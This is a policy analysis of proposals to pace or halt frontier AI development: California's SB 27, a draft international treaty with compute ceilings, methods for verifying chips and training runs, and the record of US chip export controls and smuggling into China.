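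California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap the percentage of computing that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to help with that research. Both rules would start in April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. It would apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

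Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but they describe a serious loophole in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill exempts models below 10²⁵ operations, so a company could use them for research. They think a newly trained model just under the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be available after a wait of several months. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its operations, and it wouldn't require independent checks of the reported figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium that doesn't depend on such calculations.

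### A treaty to halt training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a detailed plan for an international halt. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China and eventually cover every country. Those two countries would lead an executive council, and each could gather its own evidence about whether the other was cheating.

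The treaty's rules on hardware depend on three numbers:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents may exist only in monitored facilities.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is very low by current standards. About 320 H100s could reach it in ninety days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took roughly four times as many operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect that by the time any treaty takes effect, better methods will have made models trained at the ceiling more capable.

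The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fits the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations fairly well. Running continuously, 16 H100s do about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so an unmonitored owner would need about five years to reach the ceiling, but only about 18 days to reach 10²². The rule therefore makes it hard to break the outright ban with one small cluster, but still easy to do medium-sized runs without approval.

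Governments would use sales records, intelligence and inspections to locate existing chips, and would gather them into monitored sites. They would also track new chips from the factory onward. Owners could still run existing models at the monitored sites, and the treaty would explicitly exempt useful narrow systems such as self-driving cars. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

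One proposal holds that voluntary registration can't be relied on, since each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. The proposal also rejects the argument that old chips soon cease to matter because new ones outnumber them. If a dangerous run takes a certain number of chips, a hidden stock of that size is enough, whether it is half of the world's chips or one per cent.

The halt would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record of success in alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and expert consensus that alignment methods work. They think this could take decades. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they don't want to rely on that being enough. They therefore aim for a long delay, after which somebody might build a superintelligence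 under close international supervision.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

The paper argues that hardware limits alone would fail because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

The most predictable problem for these limits is that AI methods steadily become more efficient. The paper assumes that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match what took 10²⁶ at the start. To stay equally strict, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. The authors doubt that governments could monitor all of those, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

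Researchers also sometimes make a large advance all at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. If the computing needed fell steadily, governments would have time to notice that the treaty was weakening, but they might have no warning of another jump like this.

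Methods very different from today's might also produce AI with far less hardware. A treaty that limits large clusters would offer no protection if one of these methods succeeded.

The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would help people evade its inspections. For permitted medium-sized runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. A new method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

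Restricting research is in tension with part of the usual case for controlling hardware, which is that chips are easier and less objectionable to restrict than people. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that governments have done it before for nuclear and chemical weapons, and that only some thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

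The estimate of how many people matter is already becoming less useful, because it assumes that advancing AI takes rare human expertise, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work. If one person with a capable model can do what once took a team of specialists, inspectors can't rely only on a list of specialists. They would also have to watch how people use existing models, which is a much larger task.

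If these claims about research are right, chip controls alone can't achieve a long delay. They would still slow forbidden research, since experiments need computing too, and make a large secret project harder to run. But in later years the delay would depend mostly on the research ban, the part governments would find hardest to check.

### Why its authors don't want to wait

Scher and colleagues argue against preparing the treaty now but applying it only when AI becomes clearly dangerous. They say nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, so governments could easily act too late. They also give practical reasons why a later halt would be harder.

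Most importantly, the treaty restricts training but lets people keep running current models, which works only if none of them is dangerous. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well. They would also have to do this if a model could automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods that undo the limits on hardware. The treaty proposal describes controls on inference as more invasive and doesn't include them.

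In the meantime, there would also be more chips in more places each year, and the few companies that now dominate production could lose some of their control over it. The authors think that no government has large secret AI facilities yet, but that some may build them as they come to see superintelligence as a military matter. A treaty signed before then might prevent these sites, which would otherwise have to be found.

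These arguments have become stronger since November 2025 and now count against the treaty's design. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. By summer 2026, according to Amodei, AI was already speeding up its own development. If current models can already do a substantial part of AI research, a halt that lets everyone keep running them would need either limits on how they are used or a much stricter research ban than the one in the draft treaty.

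### How the treaty could fail

The authors believe their plan is technically sufficient but don't promise that it would last. They name several ways it could fail:

- **A country stays outside.** Members would withhold chips and manufacturing equipment, then turn to sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures, but these might not work.
- **A member cheats in secret.** A government could support a hidden project while accepting inspections everywhere else.
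- **A member breaks the treaty openly.** Inspections can reveal a breach but can't stop it, and a country that still has its AI chips might move quickly.
- **Members stop trusting the treaty.** Leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may decide that it is safer to abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves.
- **AI stops depending on huge training runs.** The authors saw early signs of this in models that become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question.

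Governments have also shown no willingness to sign the treaty in the first place. The paper acknowledges this and suggests building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries.

They also list drawbacks that would remain even if the plan worked. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and investors would lose money. A state could also abuse its power to track chips and researchers. The authors think uncontrolled development carries a greater danger of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near, since otherwise people would accept the surveillance for many years before it prevented anything.

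### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Aim | What it limits | Who must take part | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Oversight | No computing; 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations trigger duties | Developers under EU or California law | Unaffected |
| Amodei's two essays | Pacing | Use of new models for AI research; training or release when safety lags | Leading companies, then democracies, then China if possible | Unaffected |
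| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Oversight, with a power to pace | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development, if the regulator chooses | Frontier developers under US law | Unaffected unless the regulator restricts inputs |
| AI Futures Project's allocation rule | Pacing | Capabilities research, to about 5% of a company's computing | Leading US companies at first | Stay with owners, mostly serving customers |
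| SB 27 (bill) | Pacing | Share of computing for frontier research; early use of new models | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Stay with owners |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Delay, possibly for decades | Training runs, unmonitored clusters and some research | Every country, led by the United States and China | Located and monitored; may run existing models |

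None of these proposals would stop factories from making more AI chips, which was all that Berglas's minimum plan called for. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the hardware for a superintelligence, giving other countries much longer to intervene. They chose the milder version because it preserves the safe uses of current AI. As a result, the monitored data centres could hold far more computing power ten years into the treaty than at its start, and all of it would be available to the first government to leave.

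## Could inspectors find the chips and tell what they are doing?

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must be able to find any large stock of hidden chips and detect forbidden work on the chips they know about. A worldwide halt depends on both, while a plan to pace a few American companies depends mostly on the second, because outsiders already know where most of those companies' large data centres are.

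*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four checks. For the computing that owners declare, inspectors have to confirm that models and outputs were produced as the owners say, and that the models meet the rules. They also have to confirm that known data centres have no undeclared spare computing time, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A sensible cheat would target the weakest check, so strengthening the other three adds little.

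Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A few hundred H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations within three months, so their fairly optimistic conclusions don't apply to the treaty. Inspecting smaller projects would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

### A directory of chips

New chips are the easiest to account for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that lists the owner of every AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary quality, and governments could detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment. Cameras on key machines would show how many silicon wafers each factory processed. The wafers then go to a larger number of plants for cutting and packaging, so each shipment would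 need a record of its last holder, who would be responsible for any loss. Once a chip reached its buyer, the directory would link its serial number to that buyer. Owners would report resales and breakages, and inspectors would check a random sample of the entries.

Keeping the directory is mostly ordinary stock-keeping, which the main buyers, data-centre operators, can do easily. But the factories, packaging plants and buyers are in different countries, so Shavit expects that a group of governments would have to run it together.

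Location checks could help inspectors keep track of chips between visits. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the likely limit down to 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. With servers in several places, inspectors could often confirm which country a chip is in, though not which building. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by the end of 2025. The method can't reveal what a chip is computing, and inspectors would have to check in person on any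 chip with no outside connection, because it can't reply.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, as they did at Horinger, and Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat. Electricity companies already meter their large customers. These methods work today, but mainly for large sites. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That average of 150 kilowatts wouldn't attract attention in an industrial district.

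A secret government facility is harder to expose than a company's because the government also issues the building permits, oversees the electricity grid and decides who may enter its military bases. Foreign inspectors would then depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues describe three sources: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. None of them needs new technology, so governments could begin quickly. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the project, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but in a treaty with many members, the others may have no way to check an accusation based on it.

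If these three sources were independent and each had an even chance of exposing a secret project, the project would escape all three only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues describe their layers of verification as largely independent. But a government could defeat all three sources by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, so the chance of escape would be much higher than one in eight.

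The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also allows challenge inspections, in which a country can demand a visit to a site it suspects. Inspections at short notice could provide evidence to confirm a suspicion, but inspectors would still need to know which site to visit. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills 12,500 eight-chip servers and needs enough power and cooling to run them, so its owner would struggle to remove it in a few days. If a government refused entry, inspectors could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do.

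### What a one per cent error would allow

Suppose the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors lost track of 1% of them. Those 100,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The actual stock is now much larger, about 40 million if it has kept growing at its recent rate since March 2026. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the same percentage error gives:

- 1% of 40 million = 400,000 chips.
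- 400,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
- 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

In ninety days the missing chips could do about two and a half times as many operations as Grok 4's training run took. They would pass the draft treaty's ceiling in under two hours. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trained with 8-bit arithmetic might need only half the time, because an H100 can in theory do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

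To be sure that nobody could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, inspectors could lose track of at most 32,000 chips, or 0.08% of the stock. For the treaty's ceiling, they could lose track of only 320, or one chip in 125,000. The percentage they can miss shrinks as the stock grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If the total stock keeps doubling at that rate, the count has to become twice as accurate every nine months to rule out the same run.

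Subtracting known use from total sales would be far too crude a way to find the missing chips. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running, assuming that chips take about three months to go into service. The other four million, ten times the missing 400,000, were in transit or awaiting installation.

A missing chip isn't necessarily dangerous. Some will have broken, and chips scattered among thousands of owners are of little use for a large training run unless training across many sites becomes practical. If somebody gathered all 400,000 missing chips in one place, they would be hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents and needed roughly 300 megawatts. A cluster twice that size with similar chips would use as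 much power as half a million households. Searching for buildings can make up for counting errors at that scale, but not for 320 chips, which need only about half a megawatt.

### Chips sold before tracking began

A directory that starts at the factory omits chips that have already been shipped. Shavit raised this problem in 2023, when hundreds of thousands of such chips were in use. Many had no suitable security features, and governments might be unable to add them or even to find the chips. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents are now in circulation. Most are in the data centres of a few large companies, which could produce an inventory if the law required one. The last few per cent are harder to trace because they may have passed through several dealers or their paperwork may be missing. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace, and Epoch AI has to estimate their number mainly from public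 indictments and press reports.

If governments tracked every chip made from now on and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, untracked chips would fall to 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and about 2% after four. Those chips would still amount to 40 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken.

Untracked chips may not matter much for pacing. As Shavit points out, they set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors can reliably detect, and the leading models of the day may well need larger runs than that. Under a halt with a fixed ceiling, the old chips remain a danger until they wear out. AI chips last several years, though Epoch AI notes that exactly how long is disputed. A treaty that lasted decades would outlast the problem, but it would be weakest in its first years, when its members had the least reason to trust one another.

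### Checking a training run from its records

Finding a data centre is only the start. An inspector inside can count the servers and see how they are connected, but can't see the calculation. Shavit notes that a harmful model and a beneficial one need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. Shavit's answer is to make chips keep evidence that inspectors can check afterwards:

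1. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses its work and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would come out differently if anyone changed it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the model along the way.
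3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering, read the hashes, and ask for the transcripts that account for them.
4. The two sides rerun short stretches of the training on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the test allows small differences.
5. If the transcript passes, inspectors use the same cluster to check whether the run obeyed the rules. They never see the raw data or the model.

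Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, because a single one can expose a whole forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 38,600 H100-equivalents for thirty days if, as Shavit cautiously assumes, the chips work at full speed. That is 0.096% of a world stock of 40 million. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. The probability *q* that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore about 0.092%. The chance that *s* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)^*s*, which falls to 10% after about 2,500 inspections. Repeating this every month takes about 30,000 inspections a year.

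Shavit supposes that one inspector could check a thousand chips a year. At that rate, thirty inspectors would be enough. Shavit's own example, with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10²⁵ operations, needs 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Halving the size of the forbidden run doubles the work. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would require about three million inspections a year and 3,000 inspectors, more than ten times as many as the nuclear agency had. A world that had agreed to halt AI could presumably afford them.

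However, this calculation covers only chips in the directory. The early part of a run is legal, so the 90% chance of detection applies only once the run has reached about twice the limit. Detection may also come up to a month after training ends, when the owner already has the model and may have copied it. Inspectors could try to catch runs earlier by looking for smaller ones, but this would require proportionally more inspections.

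The larger problem is that nobody has a proven way to reject every false transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the rerun test, and Shavit's version has to withstand a government that knows the true history of the run and will spend more on a forgery than on the original training. Shavit left this problem open, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as open two years later. There is also no firm figure for the cost. Owners would pay for the pauses, for storing saved versions that may each take up terabytes, and for the reruns. Shavit thinks owners would accept a 1% increase in computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

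### Monitors in and around the chip

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification. The first uses security features inside the chip to record what it does. This gives the most detail, but a government has to trust a chip that its rival may have designed. The second uses network taps, which intercept data on the cables between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. The third uses sensors that measure, for example, electricity use. Inspectors estimate how much computing that power allows and check whether the declared jobs account for it. Some versions of the taps and sensors would work with chips already in use, which makes them the most promising way to monitor those chips.

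The most ambitious idea is a meter that counts a chip's operations. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. H100s already have counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point and the weakest protection against a hostile owner.

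Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, the draft treaty would rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

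| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, sales and cloud records | Who bought or rented chips | Usable now, if the law requires them |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large sites are | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whether people know of a hidden project | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Location checks | Roughly where a responding chip is | Early software |
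| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared jobs account for a site's computing | Proposed; needs new equipment and analysis |
| Checkable training transcripts | How a run proceeded and whether it was legal | Proposed; the central test is unsolved |
| On-chip meters | How many operations a chip has done | Proposed; no working prototype in Ansari's review |

Even in a finished system, someone with unlimited time alone with a chip could probably defeat its protections, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, which is easier to build than hardware that prevents it. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they warn that until much more research is done, determined states could probably get round the technical layers.

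### When training consists of running a model

Software can recognise AI training fairly well when owners don't disguise their jobs. Ansari reports classifiers that reached 95% accuracy using signs such as power use and network traffic. That is good enough to choose which jobs to examine, but not to accuse anyone. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training, and the classifier misjudged 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others, it would correctly flag 19 training jobs but also wrongly flag 49 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when owners disguise their jobs.

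These classifiers separate training from other computing, but a halt that lets people keep using current models has to separate training from inference, which used to be easier. In the older kind of training, thousands of chips work through a fixed collection of text and constantly exchange corrections to the model, while chips that serve customers need to exchange much less. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and a chip doing this does the same work as a chip answering a customer.

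Total computing use doesn't show what the chips are doing either, because companies use huge amounts for both inference and research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. An inspector who knew only OpenAI's total use couldn't tell if that split had changed.

Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the best defences against false transcripts. When the training data is a fixed collection of text, the developer can commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what the later snapshots will contain. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to all of it beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this case.

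Snapshots would still help, because a model's parameters stay the same while it serves customers and change when it learns. Under a halt, inspectors could keep a list of approved models and investigate any chip that held a different one. They could confirm that a chip was running an approved model, but not what the owner later did with the output. Under pacing, this test is much less useful, because companies would be allowed to train new models, so an unfamiliar one is no sign of wrongdoing. Inspectors would have to measure how much computing went into each model, including all the attempts, which requires the meters and transcripts that don't yet work.

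## What have chip export controls on China achieved?

The United States has been trying to keep the best AI chips out of China since October 2022. These export controls are the largest attempt yet to deny computing power to a determined state, so they are the best evidence of how such a state responds. They were meant to delay China's progress. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added more rules in December 2024, it wanted to slow both China's work on advanced AI and the growth of its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

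The controls differ from a global halt mainly because the United States restricted China while continuing to build. Chinese developers could therefore rent American chips in other countries, buy from smugglers who drew on a growing legal supply, and train their models on the output of better American ones. A halt would mostly remove these workarounds, but in one respect it would be harder to enforce. The controls only have to keep China behind, so losing a few hundred thousand chips shrinks the American lead without ending it. Under the draft treaty, a few hundred missing chips could be enough to break the ceiling.

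### Chips made to fit the rules

The first rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised a year later, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It blocked a chip only if the chip both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

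In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for link speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H800 has the same score, and Nvidia could no longer sell it to China.

Nvidia then made the H20, which calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory. A model writes its answers one word fragment at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each fragment, so memory speed often limits inference more than calculation speed does. The H20 was therefore much better at inference than its score suggested. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US government began requiring licences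 for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Blocked by the 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Made to fit the 2022 rule; blocked in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 | Made to fit the 2023 rule; licence needed from April 2025 |
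| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Blocked |

A limit on one measure of performance gives manufacturers a reason to improve the others. The draft treaty would have the same weakness if it counted only calculating speed. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would then allow 107 H20s, which together have far more memory than 16 H100s.

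### Looser rules, then tighter ones

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. According to Brookings, the rule would have placed no restrictions on allies, blocked almost all sales to countries of concern, and subjected everyone else to quantity limits and a lot of paperwork. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In July it allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

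In December 2025 the US government went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much better chip. The bureau set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences. A chip qualifies if it scores under 21,000 and its memory speed is under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Federal Register text also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

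The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that some researchers estimated these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s. That would have added about 50% to China's total stock of AI computing at the end of 2025. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026.

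The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.
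- Chip factories must check more carefully whom they are making AI chips for.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

A combined score of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, which could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in ninety days. That would be a very small training run for a leading company, but it is more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

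Chinese companies can still legally buy American chips inside the United States, because export controls don't cover domestic sales. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls this a loophole and describes how the American branch of a blacklisted Chinese server maker used it. McGuire expects Congress to pass further restrictions by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would block sales of the best chipmaking machines that China can still buy.

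Policy therefore reversed at least twice within two years, under pressure from a company that wanted to sell chips and legislators who wanted to block the sales. A halt lasting decades would require governments to be far more consistent.

### How many chips reached China illegally

Estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases. The median estimate from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, is that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about a tenth of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

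Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts assume that these cases reveal perhaps a quarter of all smuggling, which would give a total of about 1.1 million. But they also allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, so their median estimate is lower, at about 530,000.

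The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. For 2024, the analysts assume between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and add an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Extending this estimate to 2025 gives about 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods, the analysts estimate 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, although both rely on much of the same reporting.

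*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for a firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a later and higher estimate. It reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That much power would run 800,000 to 1.2 million H100s, depending on whether the figure includes cooling. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so they would add up to more H100-equivalents.

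Part of their evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, only China counts it as trade between the two, and China reports 75 times as much of that server trade as Taiwan does. Most ordinary servers are legal to export, so the gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling. But servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a machine full of top AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

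Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together these come to about $15 million, while the prosecutions and customs data suggest billions.

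### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

In the largest prosecution, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, in March 2026. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and running the servers would have taken over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. A regulator who compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply could have noticed the mismatch before the servers shipped.

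Most of the allegations are still unproven in court. The Hao Global case ended in a plea deal, but it involved only 1,776 H100s. Penalties are small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the bureau had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous year. More than half came from Applied Materials, for shipping chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes smugglers who got past inspections by showing auditors replica servers that didn't work and sending the real ones elsewhere.

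On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He insisted that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this testimony was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to CyberScoop.

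Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China, and McGuire found his answers evasive. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, when it had no customers, no experience of running data centres and very little money. It then imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, but hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

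Epoch AI counts the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If they did reach China, a cluster of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under four weeks. Existing records also fall far short of the directory that Shavit proposed. The world's largest seller of AI chips lost track of more than a third of what one major customer had bought, even though it had strong reasons to satisfy its own government.

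### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally use advanced chips legally as long as someone else owned them and kept them outside China. Megaspeed bought servers, installed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the US government began to map such arrangements in August, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.

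The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is even less certain than the amount they smuggle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. This is only an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent, since customers all over the world share that capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its policies without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

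Rented chips are at least easier to cut off than smuggled ones. Within weeks of the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. It is too early to know how much computing Chinese companies will lose.

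### Huawei's chips

China's main domestic supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are roughly comparable to the H100. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told senators that December that the best American designs were around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many chips (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

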